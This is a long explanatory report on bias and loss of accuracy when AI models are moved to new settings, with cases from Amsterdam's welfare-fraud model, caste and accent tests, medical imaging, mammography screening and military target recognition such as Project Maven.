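The same rates imply that reviewers had labelled about 60% of the foreign applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. Foreign applicants may have made more mistakes, or reviewers may have judged them more strictly. The labels alone can't show which explanation is right, because they record the reviewers' judgments.

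Smart Check had a different bias from the caseworkers it was meant to replace, so it had not simply copied a suspicion of foreigners from them. When the city examined the caseworkers' choices, it found that foreign applicants seemed less likely than Dutch ones to face a needless investigation. Women were more likely to face one than men.

The city decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of all applicants in each group. The first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of foreign applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. The share was almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one. The city chose this measure because a needless investigation is itself a burden. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

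The developers reweighted the training data to reduce the gap. Suppose reviewers had labelled 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western ones as worth investigating. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as about 0.83, both groups contribute 50 such cases. Counting each of the other 60 Western applicants as about 0.83 and each of the other 40 non-Western ones as 1.25 balances them too, so the model can no longer lower its training error by treating nationality, or a proxy for it, as a sign of risk.

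On past applications, this almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The City of Amsterdam stated in the Dutch algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But equalising one kind of error often makes another less equal, and the correction widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, as well as the difference in how often a flag was wrong for Dutch and foreign applicants.

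The city then used the corrected model on all new applications from June to August 2023. The bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreign ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also failed at its main task. Investigations increased, but they were barely more likely to uncover a problem than those caseworkers started themselves. In late November 2023, the city announced it would shelve the project.

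Lighthouse Reports attributes some of the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, probably because worthwhile cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. A higher threshold could have reduced the false alarms. The reversal is harder to explain. The developers had balanced the groups using old applications, and the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that affected the groups unequally. Chance may also have contributed, because the pilot lasted only three months.

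### Caste in language models

Language models can also respond to proxies for caste. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tested whether models stereotype people when a question hints at their group only through typical characteristics. Some of its questions don't contain enough information for an answer, so a model should respond that the answer can't be determined. On the usual scale for such tests, 0 means no overall lean towards the stereotype, and 1 means the model gives the stereotyped answer every time.

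When the questions only hinted at caste, the open models averaged 0.60, their highest score for any attribute in the test. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.71 for caste, compared with 0.38 for gender. Two small closed models, Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.23) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.15), also leaned towards the stereotype, but less strongly.

OpenAI's open models did badly even when the question named the caste. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.41 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.39. The larger model's score was worse than the 0.32 it got for gender when the question only hinted at gender. Developers seem to have done less to prevent stereotypes about caste than about gender, perhaps because most of them work in countries where caste is less familiar.

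When the text did contain the answer, caste scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.14, so the models' main mistake was to fill gaps in the information with stereotypes. An employer who asked such a model which of two applicants had probably caused a problem might get the lower-caste applicant's name when there was no way to know.

Some developers appear to have trained their models to avoid the subject. *IndiCASA* (2025) tested small open models and found that Google's Gemma models often refused to answer prompts that mentioned caste or religion. Such a refusal depends on the model detecting the topic, so it may not help a person whose caste is only apparent from a surname or a family occupation.

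Tests that ask a model to fill in a missing word are harder to interpret. In *AMBEDKAR* (2025), GPT-4o favoured higher castes such as Brahmins and Kayasthas over Dalits, at the bottom of the caste order, and DeepSeek V3 had a similar bias. In one test sentence, about who had formed India's nobility through physical power, a model filled in "Kshatriyas", the traditional warrior class. The researchers count this answer as harmful, although it could also show knowledge of the traditional order.

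Hiring conversations are closer to real use. The University of Washington (2024) reported that seven of eight models produced a significant amount of biased text in conversations about race and caste, and that caste was the bigger problem. These models are now old, but if a recruiter's chatbot still behaved this way, it could put off qualified lower-caste applicants before anyone had assessed their work.

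### Accents as a sign of origin

A person's accent can reveal where they come from even if their words don't. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared how helpful speech models were to people with different accents. Another model rated 2,880 answers from 1 to 5, and across all the models tested, accent had no significant effect on the ratings. The largest gap reported for a single model was in LFM2-Audio, whose answers scored 0.59 points higher for speakers with a southern British accent than for those with an Eastern European accent.

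A clearer pattern emerged when the judge had to choose between answers to speakers with different accents. Answers to Eastern European speakers won only 31.6% of their comparisons and lost overall to answers for every other accent. In such cases, the models gave people less useful advice because of how they spoke. The judge found no difference in respectfulness in 88% of comparisons, so someone who gets worse advice in an equally polite tone has little chance of noticing.

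Accent bias also depends on the task. *VIBE* (2026) used recordings of real speakers to measure how much models' answers varied with accent. In a check with 24 speakers, the average variation score was 8.25 for giving advice and 1.97 for reviewing job candidates, the lowest of five tasks. Advice also scored highest and candidate reviews lowest in the main test, which used other speakers and a different text. The models that were most biased in one test tended to be the most biased in the other, so the differences between models are unlikely to be chance. The low score for candidate reviews is reassuring for job applicants, but small differences can still decide who gets an interview.

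## Models validated in one country and used in another

When a hospital adopts a model from abroad, its scanners, patients and methods of recording diagnoses may all differ from those behind the training data. Developers can check how well a model copes with such differences through external validation, which means testing the finished model on data from a place or institution that supplied none of its training data. Models often do worse on these tests, and sometimes hardly better than guessing. But crossing a national border doesn't reliably predict how much worse a model will do. Some American X-ray models did better in Spain than in another American hospital.

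### What changes from one hospital to the next

X-rays of the same patient can look different, unlike roofs and household objects, which look different abroad because the things themselves differ. Scanners vary in their detectors and settings, and software then adjusts the brightness and contrast of each image. Rafferty and Rajan note that the large public X-ray collections were also shrunk and adjusted for contrast in different ways before release. This gives each collection its own pattern of brightness and can hide small signs of disease such as lung nodules.

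Datasets also differ in how ill their patients are. MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 X-rays from a Boston hospital, comes from intensive care, while CheXpert, the Californian collection, also includes outpatients. Intensive-care images often show breathing tubes and drains, and the disease is usually severe. A model trained to detect pneumonia on such images may miss a mild case in an outpatient. The same can happen between countries if people see a doctor early in one and wait until they are very ill in the other.

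Doctors also sort what they see into different categories. PadChest, the Spanish collection, has a label for any cloudy area ("opacidad"), and the NIH collection has one called "infiltration". Rafferty and Rajan left both labels out of their comparison because they were too broad to match with a specific disease elsewhere. Such differences can make a model look worse than it is, because a test counts a sensible answer as a mistake if the local label follows a different definition.

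### The same model where a disease is rarer

Even if a model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, its positive results become less reliable where the disease is rarer. Suppose both are 90% and the model examines 1,000 people in a region where 20% are ill. It finds 180 of the 200 ill people and raises false alarms for 80 of the 800 healthy ones. Of its 260 positive results, 180 are right, or 69%. In a region where 2% are ill, it finds 18 of the 20 ill people and raises 98 false alarms. Now only 18 of its 116 positive results are right, or 16%. Researchers call this share the model's precision:

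precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Where the disease is rare, doctors would have to re-examine more than five healthy people for every ill person the model finds. A negative result is less reliable where the disease is common. If 20% of people have the disease, 1 in 37 of those with a negative result is ill, compared with 1 in 442 if 2% have it.

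Base rates can differ a good deal within one country. Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2026), in *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*, tested a chest X-ray system on images from the Bangkok hospital where they had developed it and from 13 other Thai hospitals. Tuberculosis appeared in 10% of the Bangkok test images and 18% of the others. AUC doesn't depend on how many people are ill, so a hospital can't work out from AUC alone how many of the model's alarms will be false.

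### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

A model can also get good results by recognising where an image comes from. Suppose developers combine 1,000 X-rays from an intensive-care unit, where 40% of patients have pneumonia, with 1,000 from a clinic, where 5% do. If all the unit's images and none of the clinic's have a small letter in one corner, a model could give every image with the letter a high score and every other image a low one. Its AUC on the combined images would be 75%, even though it used no information about the lungs. It would do no better than chance on images from either place alone.

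Real X-rays contain plenty of such marks. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to tell from the pixels alone which of four collections an image came from. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, but the network's average sensitivity was 98.5%. It couldn't rely on the angle of the X-ray, because the researchers had kept only one standard view. They suspect it used text printed on the images, the scanner's characteristics and the way each hospital processes its pictures.

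This shows that the marks exist, but not that models for detecting disease use them. Rafferty and Rajan trained each of their disease models on a single collection, so the collection's overall look could not help a model tell sick patients from healthy ones. Marks that vary within a hospital could still help, as chest drains did in the study by Olesen and colleagues. A model trained only on one hospital's images may also misread images from another hospital if their brightness and contrast differ.

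Rafferty and Rajan trained seven networks on the NIH collection, from a hospital in Maryland, and found that performance fell more at two other American sites than in Spain. Their average AUC was 90% on new images from the same hospital, 82% in Spain, 62% in Boston and 51% in California. Networks trained on the Boston and Spanish images also did badly on the Californian ones, averaging 52% and 59%, so that collection may be part of the problem. Its labels are unreliable, which may be one cause.

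Some results are too erratic to attribute to differences between hospitals. Of two related networks trained in Boston, ResNet50 scored 84% on the Spanish images and ResNeXt101 scored 49%. The researchers used the same random seed for every training run, so chance may have contributed. They conclude that the pairing of training and test hospitals matters more than the choice of network, but the Boston results fit that conclusion poorly.

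Keeping the old threshold added to the errors on the Californian images. The ResNet50 trained in Spain had a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 0.5% on them, so it flagged nearly every image. A new threshold would not have made it accurate, because its AUC there was only 64%.

### From Norway and Sweden to Nepal

One of the largest reported drops in model performance between countries comes from endoscopy, in which a doctor examines the gut with a camera on a flexible tube. Most public collections of endoscopy images come from Europe. Oli, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, collected 1,300 images from 290 patients at Dhulikhel Hospital in Nepal to find out whether models trained on European images would work in South Asia. They hope AI will one day help health workers there who have no specialist to consult.

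They trained two kinds of network on each of two European collections. HyperKvasir comes from Norway, and GastroVision comes from two hospitals in Norway and Sweden. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision with sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

F1 is 1 if the model finds every true case without a false alarm and 0 if it finds none. It is low if either precision or sensitivity is low, so a model can't get a good score by raising an alarm for everyone.

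| Training images | Network | F1 on its own test images | F1 in Nepal | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperKvasir | ResNet-50 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 75 |
| HyperKvasir | DenseNet-121 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 67 |
| GastroVision | ResNet-50 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 45 |
| GastroVision | DenseNet-121 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 32 |

The average drop is 54.8 points, which the paper gives as 54. The drops vary widely, partly because the HyperKvasir networks started with higher scores. The GastroVision networks, which were trained on data from two hospitals, did much worse than the HyperKvasir networks on home data but slightly better on data from Nepal.

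Several things besides the patients and the equipment could have lowered the Nepalese scores. F1 depends on the base rate, because precision does. In the example with 90% sensitivity and specificity, the same model has an F1 of 0.78 where 20% of people are ill and 0.26 where 2% are. The mix of findings in Nepal was also bound to differ from the European one, because the team had listed findings common in South Asia and searched the hospital's logbook for patients who had them.

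The labels also differed, so Oli and colleagues had to translate the European categories into their own 18 and remove images that fitted none of them. An image in their own collection can have several labels, such as one for the part of the gut and another for a polyp. The kind of classifier they tested normally picks only one category, so it can be correct and still miss the other labels.

Experts also found the Nepalese images hard to classify. Three of them independently described 100 images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.51 for anatomical landmarks, 0.53 for the section of the gut and 0.62 for abnormalities, all below the 0.667 that statisticians usually want for even tentative conclusions. This much disagreement would lower any model's score. But the experts still agreed far more than they would by chance, so their disagreement probably can't explain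 an F1 of 0.12 by itself.

The way the images were selected could have improved or worsened the models' results. The hospital couldn't store videos, so the collection contains only pictures that a doctor thought worth saving. Two senior specialists then removed blurred images and favored those that showed disease or a clear landmark. Clearer pictures should have helped the models, but a larger share of unusual findings would have hurt them.

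Two networks trained on the Nepalese images also did poorly. Their mean average precision, a different measure that also runs from 0 to 1, was 0.18 and 0.30 with every category weighted equally. It rose to about 0.40 for both when they were first trained on the Norwegian images in HyperKvasir. The Norwegian images were therefore useful for the Nepalese task, and some of the difficulty comes from the Nepalese collection being small and having rare categories.

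The results are good evidence that these four classifiers would fail at Dhulikhel Hospital. They don't show how much of the failure is due to the move from Europe to South Asia, because the researchers did not test the classifiers at another European hospital. The researchers also could not check the effect of equipment, because they knew which endoscope was used for only 17% of the images.

Five general-purpose models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, described the Nepalese images better. The best, Google's Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.73 out of 1 for agreement with the experts, but the averages across the models were only 0.31 for landmarks and 0.41 for abnormalities. A health worker without specialist training would have trouble spotting the mistakes. There was no European comparison either, so these scores are not evidence of geographic bias.

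### Smaller losses with more data

An older study of intensive care found much smaller losses on average. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, used records of 70,126 stays at 179 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. For each of the ten hospitals with the most stays, they built a simple statistical model that predicted which patients would die in hospital, based mainly on age, vital signs and laboratory results. They then applied each hospital's model to the others.

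AUC fell by a median of 1.8 points, but the change depended heavily on the pair of hospitals. A quarter of the transfers lost more than 6.5 points, and another quarter gained more than 3.2. The model from the hospital with the most stays typically lost 8.7 points, so a model developed at a large hospital does not necessarily transfer well to others.

The predicted risks were often wrong even where the model ranked patients well. If a model correctly gives 100 patients a 20% risk of dying, about 20 of them will die. Singh and colleagues found that most transferred models were too extreme, overstating the danger for high-risk patients and understating it for low-risk ones. A hospital that rationed intensive-care beds by these predictions would give some patients too much priority and others too little. Death rates also differed, from 3.9% at the lower quartile of hospitals to 9.3% at the upper.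 The data did not come from scanners, so these gaps must come from the patients, their care or the records.

When the researchers pooled hospitals into four regions and moved models between regions, the median loss in AUC fell to 0.1 points and the predicted risks were nearly right. Training on several hospitals probably keeps a model from relying on one hospital's practices. But the regional models were also trained on 5,000 stays instead of 1,631, which alone would have made them more stable.

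Results from the Thai X-ray system suggest that a model trained at a single hospital can stay accurate at others if its data are good enough. Chamveha and colleagues trained it on most of a collection of 874,858 images from Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok. Its average AUC was 99.4% there and 97.0% at the 13 other hospitals. Radiologists had checked the labels in both test sets, which removes one likely cause of the losses between the American and Spanish collections. Even so, the drop of 2.4 points means that the chance of the system scoring a healthy patient above a sick one rose fivefold, from 0.6% to 3%. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the system. All the hospitals are in Thailand, so the test did not measure its accuracy abroad.

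### Sex and age carry over, race does not

Some of what a model learns from American X-rays holds in other countries. In *Lost in Translation*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues trained networks on three US collections to recognise a patient's sex, age group or race. They expected every network to do badly abroad, and tested them on seven collections from Brazil, China, India, Japan, Spain and Vietnam.

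The networks predicted sex and age well. AUC for sex was above 98% on the American images and above 90% on most of the foreign ones, and AUC for age was above 80% on both sets. The networks for race had scored above 82% in the US, but abroad the racial mix they predicted differed greatly from the make-up of the population.

The evidence on race is weaker because the foreign collections didn't record it, so Bachina and colleagues could only compare the networks' outputs with national censuses. This check is reasonable in the four Asian countries, where more than 99% of people would count as "Asian" in the American census, but poor in Brazil, where about 44% would count as white and a hospital's patients may not resemble the country as a whole.

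Sex affects anatomy in much the same way everywhere, but American racial categories depend partly on history and custom. A model may identify a patient's race from signs that accompany it only in American hospitals. If so, a technique that stops the model from using race may work in the US and have little effect elsewhere.

A network for detecting disease may not transfer between hospitals as well as one for recognising sex. Hospitals everywhere record sex in nearly the same way, and both sexes are common, whereas pneumonia is rarer and recorded less consistently. The disease models that Rafferty and Rajan moved between hospitals lost far more accuracy, although they used some of the same American collections.

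### What a Swedish trial shows about other countries

Breast cancer screening offers stronger evidence than any of these tests, because AI has been tried on real patients in a randomised trial, Sweden's MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the trial, which compared screening with and without AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). In the trial, AI estimated the risk of cancer and sent each mammogram to one radiologist or two depending on that risk, as Lund University explains. It also marked suspicious areas for them.

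According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading by 44%. False alarms did not rise significantly. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, but this difference could be due to chance.

These results depend on how Sweden organises screening as well as on the software. Most of the saving came from skipping second readings, so a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram couldn't make the same saving. Germany is a closer match because two radiologists also read each mammogram there, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that screening in Germany found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with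 AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark, the rates were 8.2 and 7.0. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

Results are harder to predict beyond northern Europe. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, combined 14 studies in which AI read mammograms on its own. The average AUC was 89%, but they would expect a new study's AUC to fall between 73% and 96%. They conclude that a screening programme can't assume the average will apply to it and should test the software locally first. In one of the studies, AUC was 86% for American women and 90% for Swedish women.

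Choosing a different product may not help much. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that four systems scored between 92.1% and 92.8% on Norwegian mammograms. That range is much narrower than the one Ciurescu and colleagues found, which suggests that the women screened and the screening programme matter more than the product. The comparison is rough, because the studies in their review also differed in design.

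Software also changes over time. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara, and a country that buys the program today would probably get a version that the trial did not test. In Norway, version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but it was no better at picking out cancers that appeared between screenings.

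A model can perform badly when it is transferred to a new setting. In a 2022 result from the University of California, Los Angeles, a model that had passed earlier tests found 54% of cancers, while radiologists found 82%, Allegretto reports in *AI may not be generalizable to diverse mammography populations*. The model also raised more false alarms. When the researchers combined its results with the radiologists' readings, they found 81% of cancers, about the same as the radiologists alone. A clinic that used the model because it had no radiologist would have missed 46% of cancers.

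The Swedish trial is therefore good evidence for countries that screen similar women and read each mammogram twice. For other countries, it is mainly a reason to run their own trials.

### Changing only the name of the country

Researchers can test a language model by changing only the patient's country. Munira and Kabir (2026), in *Does Country Matter?*, did this with records from a health survey in rural Bangladesh. They told two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, whether a person had diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and a few other risk factors, and asked for a yes or no on chronic kidney disease. They then replaced "Bangladesh" with each of 25 other countries.

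The test used 156 people, 65 of them with kidney disease, whom both models had classified correctly when they were described as Bangladeshis. Qwen3 identified all 65 cases when the stated country was India, Spain or the United States, but only 57 for France or Sri Lanka, 51 for Afghanistan and 50 for Norway or Iceland. Mistral's results hardly changed, except that it wrongly diagnosed kidney disease in 20 of the 91 healthy people when the stated country was the United Arab Emirates.

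Qwen3's answers did not follow the base rates of kidney disease, which might reasonably make a doctor slower to suspect it in a country where it is rare. The disease is relatively common in Tonga, Mauritius and the Maldives and much less common in Norway and Iceland, yet the model missed more cases when given any of these five country names than when given "Bangladesh". Munira and Kabir suggest that its answers reflect what its training text associates with each country.

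The test included only the 156 of 284 surveyed people whom every model had diagnosed correctly, so changing the country could never improve the score. Some of the other 128 might have received a correct diagnosis if they had been presented as Norwegians. The reported significance tests have the same weakness, because every changed diagnosis counted as an error. The experiment shows that a country's name can change a diagnosis, but not that "Bangladesh" gives the most accurate one or that larger models behave in the same way.

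Larger models react to a country's name in harmless tasks. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) gave five models 100 requests unrelated to place, with and without a short user profile naming one of 193 countries. Without a profile, the answers almost never mentioned the country. With one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 16% of answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 17%. When a user whose profile named Kiribati asked for a metaphor about time, Qwen3 8B wrote about the tide in Kiribati.

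Col and Chan acknowledge that many users would welcome some local references, but the effect was uneven. Claude mentioned the user's country about 1.4 to 1.6 times as often as average for countries in Oceania, and about 0.8 times as often for those in Asia. The researchers counted only explicit place names, so they would have missed subtler changes, such as simpler or less detailed answers for some countries. A company that adds a customer's location to every request, perhaps only to show the right currency, may also be changing the model's other answers.

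### How chatbots rank places

*The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham), the largest recent study of how a chatbot compares places, found that GPT-4o mini tends to favour rich and well-documented ones. The researchers sent the model 20.3 million questions between March and May 2025. Each question named two places and asked which had, for example, smarter people or better bread, and the model had to answer with one name.

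The researchers compared 197 countries, and states, cities and neighbourhoods in a few of them, on 311 qualities. They asked about every pair twice, in both orders, because a model may choose whichever name comes first. A country gained a point if it won both times, lost a point if it lost both times, and scored nothing otherwise. Ranking all the countries on one quality took 38,612 questions.

All the high-income countries ranked near the top for smart people. Most African countries ranked near the bottom, and Chad was last. France ranked first for both artistic people and good bread. Much of sub-Saharan Africa and the Arabian Peninsula ranked low for bread, although both have rich baking traditions.

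Kerche and colleagues attribute this partly to the amount of text about each place. About 93% of the training text for an earlier GPT model was in English. Brunei and the Marshall Islands, which have few people to write about them, ranked lowest for art and bread. The researchers also blame repetition, since people online may praise French bread far more often than Sudanese bread. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers couldn't inspect the model's training data to test them.

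The method makes the bias look stronger than it would in an ordinary conversation. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for the best country without forcing a choice, it gave a long answer with several criteria, though the countries it listed were all rich and mostly Western. The scores count wins but ignore their margins, so a slight but consistent preference can put a country at the top. The study tested only one small model, which is now old, and asked questions only in English. Some questions, such as which country is safer, have partly factual answers, so a low rank on those need not reflect bias.

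*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek all put the United States first more often than any other country when recommending travel destinations. ChatGPT also ranked it first for wine regions, ahead of France, Italy and Spain. Since DeepSeek also favours the United States as a destination, English training text may be a better explanation than the developer's own country. But DeepSeek favoured European cities over American ones for weekend trips. A small country with good beaches but little English text about them could lose visitors if these models rarely recommend it.

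## Military recognition systems in unfamiliar terrain, weather and viewing angles

Military models learn to recognise tanks and missiles from past wars and exercises, but the next war may take place in a different landscape and season, against different equipment. A hospital can test a model bought from abroad on its own patients before relying on it, but an army usually can't run an equivalent test because it has no images of a future battle. The enemy can also change its appearance on purpose, as Russian forces have done by painting stripes on their vehicles to confuse Ukrainian drones.

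### Why armies lack the right images

A program that recognises objects in satellite images needs tens of thousands of labelled examples of each type, such as the Russian T-72 tank, according to *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be…* (2023), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The examples must vary in viewing angle, lighting and how much of the object is hidden. Armies can collect some of these examples in peacetime, but others exist only once a war has begun.

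A maker of self-driving cars can film more pedestrians whenever it needs to, but, as Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) points out, Russian and Chinese anti-aircraft missiles are much harder to photograph from every side. Armed forces also tend to have many images of one kind, such as overhead drone video, and few of any other, because they collected what was useful at the time.

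Armed forces have sometimes discarded or spoiled the data they collected. Hard drives on American submarine-hunting aircraft were wiped after every mission, according to The Economist's *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. Maven is a US military programme that began in 2017 by using AI to find objects in drone video. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's first labellers, volunteers from the armed services, were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images.

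### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

Armed forces publish few test results, so the clearest evidence on what goes wrong comes from open research. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) used radar images, which can be taken by day or night and in any weather. Networks now score about 99% on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Shaya trained a network on these images with the vehicle blanked out, leaving only a narrow frame of ground around the edge. The network still identified the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

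The network could do this because the ground around each vehicle looks much the same in the training and test images. A high score on MSTAR is therefore weak evidence that a network would recognise the same vehicle elsewhere.

Shaya used a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types to test the effect of a change of place. The network learned from images taken on sandstone and bare soil, and was tested on vehicles at a factory, in a city and in woodland. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

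| What the network saw | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

In the new scenes, hiding the background raised accuracy by 8 points, so the background was causing some of the errors. Even with it hidden, the network was wrong more than two thirds of the time. One reason may be that the "vehicle only" images still contained a lot of ground. They showed a square 80 pixels wide, while a typical vehicle fits in a box 45 pixels wide, so about two thirds of the square was not vehicle. The training images also showed 29 of the 40 vehicle types only on sandstone, which gave the network little chance to learn which features of those vehicles stay the same on other ground.

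Some military experts expect foundation models to reduce this problem. Pierson (2026) writes in *Sensing the Threat* that these models already help systems cope with new sensors and environments using fewer labelled images. Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government. In Shaya's results, however, a foundation model trained on about 180,000 radar images scored only 16.8% in the new scenes, and was better than the ordinary network at guessing vehicles from the familiar ground alone. This was one model, adapted in one way, so others may do better.

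### A new angle or sensor

A radar looking down steeply receives echoes from different parts of a vehicle than one looking from the side. Shaya measured the effect by training each network on 230 images per vehicle type and changing only the viewing angles. Networks trained at a single angle were right 83% to 89% of the time at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, because each angle then had fewer images.

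Adding training images from a new angle for only some vehicle types can make a model worse at recognizing the others. In one test, the network was trained on no images from within 45 degrees of the test angle, and it was right 22% of the time. Shaya then added images from the test angle for most of the types. Accuracy on the remaining types fell to 9%, mostly because the network mistook them for the types that had been added. An army can photograph its own vehicles from all sides but has few such pictures of the enemy's. If the effect carries over to military vehicles, training a model on pictures of friendly tanks from more angles could lead it to mistake more enemy tanks for friendly ones.

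A new sensor may also use a different radar frequency or produce less detailed images. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists coping with such differences and learning from few labelled images among the basic requirements for these systems.

The best-known military failure of this kind involved a change in both sensor and viewing angle. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time, although its confidence suggested 90%.

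The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, so the test can't show which of them caused the failure. Simpson gave approximate figures in public remarks, and Defense One does not report how many images the program examined. The test is five years old, and it shows that a large, unnoticed failure is possible but not how common such failures are today.

### Why overconfidence is worse than low accuracy

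A recognition model usually attaches a confidence score to each answer. Like the predicted risks of death in intensive care, these scores can become unreliable in new conditions, as they did in Simpson's test.

An ordinary classifier's confidence can stay high in unfamiliar conditions because it divides a total score of 100% among the categories it was trained on, and none of them is for objects unlike anything in its training images. If a snow-covered launcher looks slightly more like a lorry than like any other category, the classifier may give "lorry" a very high score.

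A commander can plan around a system known to be inaccurate, for instance by using it only to suggest where analysts should look. Suppose staff pass on only detections with confidence scores above 80%. If a system is right 25% of the time and its scores are about 25%, staff pass on nothing and know they have to search for themselves. If an equally inaccurate system gives scores of about 90%, they pass on everything, and 75 of every 100 detections are wrong. Raising the threshold doesn't help if wrong detections score as high as correct ones.

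An inflated confidence score can also outweigh good evidence. Suppose the system reports a missile launcher with 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1. A drone then films the spot and records something four times as likely to appear if there is no launcher as if there is one. A commander who trusts the score will lower the odds to 9 to 4, or a 69% chance of a launcher. But if such reports are right only 25% of the time, the odds start at 1 to 3 and fall to 1 to 12, or an 8% chance.

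Pierson writes that American intelligence and defence organisations have little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores and uncertainty, and they have less time to make up for this as the pace increases. According to GZERO Media (2026), the Maven system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that one officer described approving its conclusions with a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." Staff who can't check everything are likely to check the low scores first, so they would miss mistakes with high confidence scores.

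### Maven in the desert, the jungle and the snow

Maven's first algorithms were deployed in Somalia in 2017, where they sometimes labelled clouds as flying school buses. Kraus reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. The software improved in the dry places where American drones were flying. In one recording, Maven took less than a second to detect a shepherd walking into the path of a planned strike, whereas an analyst had taken 40 seconds.

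An unnamed former US defence official who had worked with Maven told CSIS in 2023 that the programme had good labelled images of deserts under clear skies and a high sun, but that performance dropped in a snowy landscape. The official gave no figures.

*AI Warfare Is Already Here*, Manson's Bloomberg article, gave accuracy figures the following year, and York (2024) repeats them in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. York gives no figure for soldiers in snow. They may have done worse there too, so the figures don't show whether snow widened the gap between soldiers and Maven. They also don't show how often each reported a tank where there was none.

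According to Manson's 2026 book, models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust. Manson told The Wire China that scores fell to between 10% and 30% at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks, and they couldn't tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret. An army that can't make this distinction may attack a wreck or count a working tank as destroyed.

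Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still made ten false detections per square kilometre, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, searching an area 20 kilometres by 20 would produce 4,000 false detections. Where real targets are scarce, most detections would be false, as with a test for a rare disease.

All of these accuracy figures for Maven come from one reporter, so their repetition in several publications doesn't make them more certain. Outsiders have little other evidence, because Maven's budget is classified and, Kraus writes, the programme has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years. Even Maven's own team found it hard to judge the algorithms, partly because it had no baseline for how well people did the same work.

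### How a model goes out of date during a war

A model that works at the start of a war can become less accurate as the war continues. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the images change, as when snow covers a tank. In a label shift, each type of object looks the same but some types become more common, for instance because an army has lost its tanks and now sends lorries. In a concept shift, the same image needs a different label, as when a captured tank looks the same but now carries the other side's crew.

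New images help with a covariate shift, but a concept shift also requires someone to find out what has changed and correct the labels. Changes in people's behaviour can also cause a concept shift. If soldiers start moving ammunition in ordinary vans, a van on a road near the front may no longer be civilian. A model that still treats every van as harmless will miss the ammunition, but retraining it to treat vans as targets will endanger civilians.

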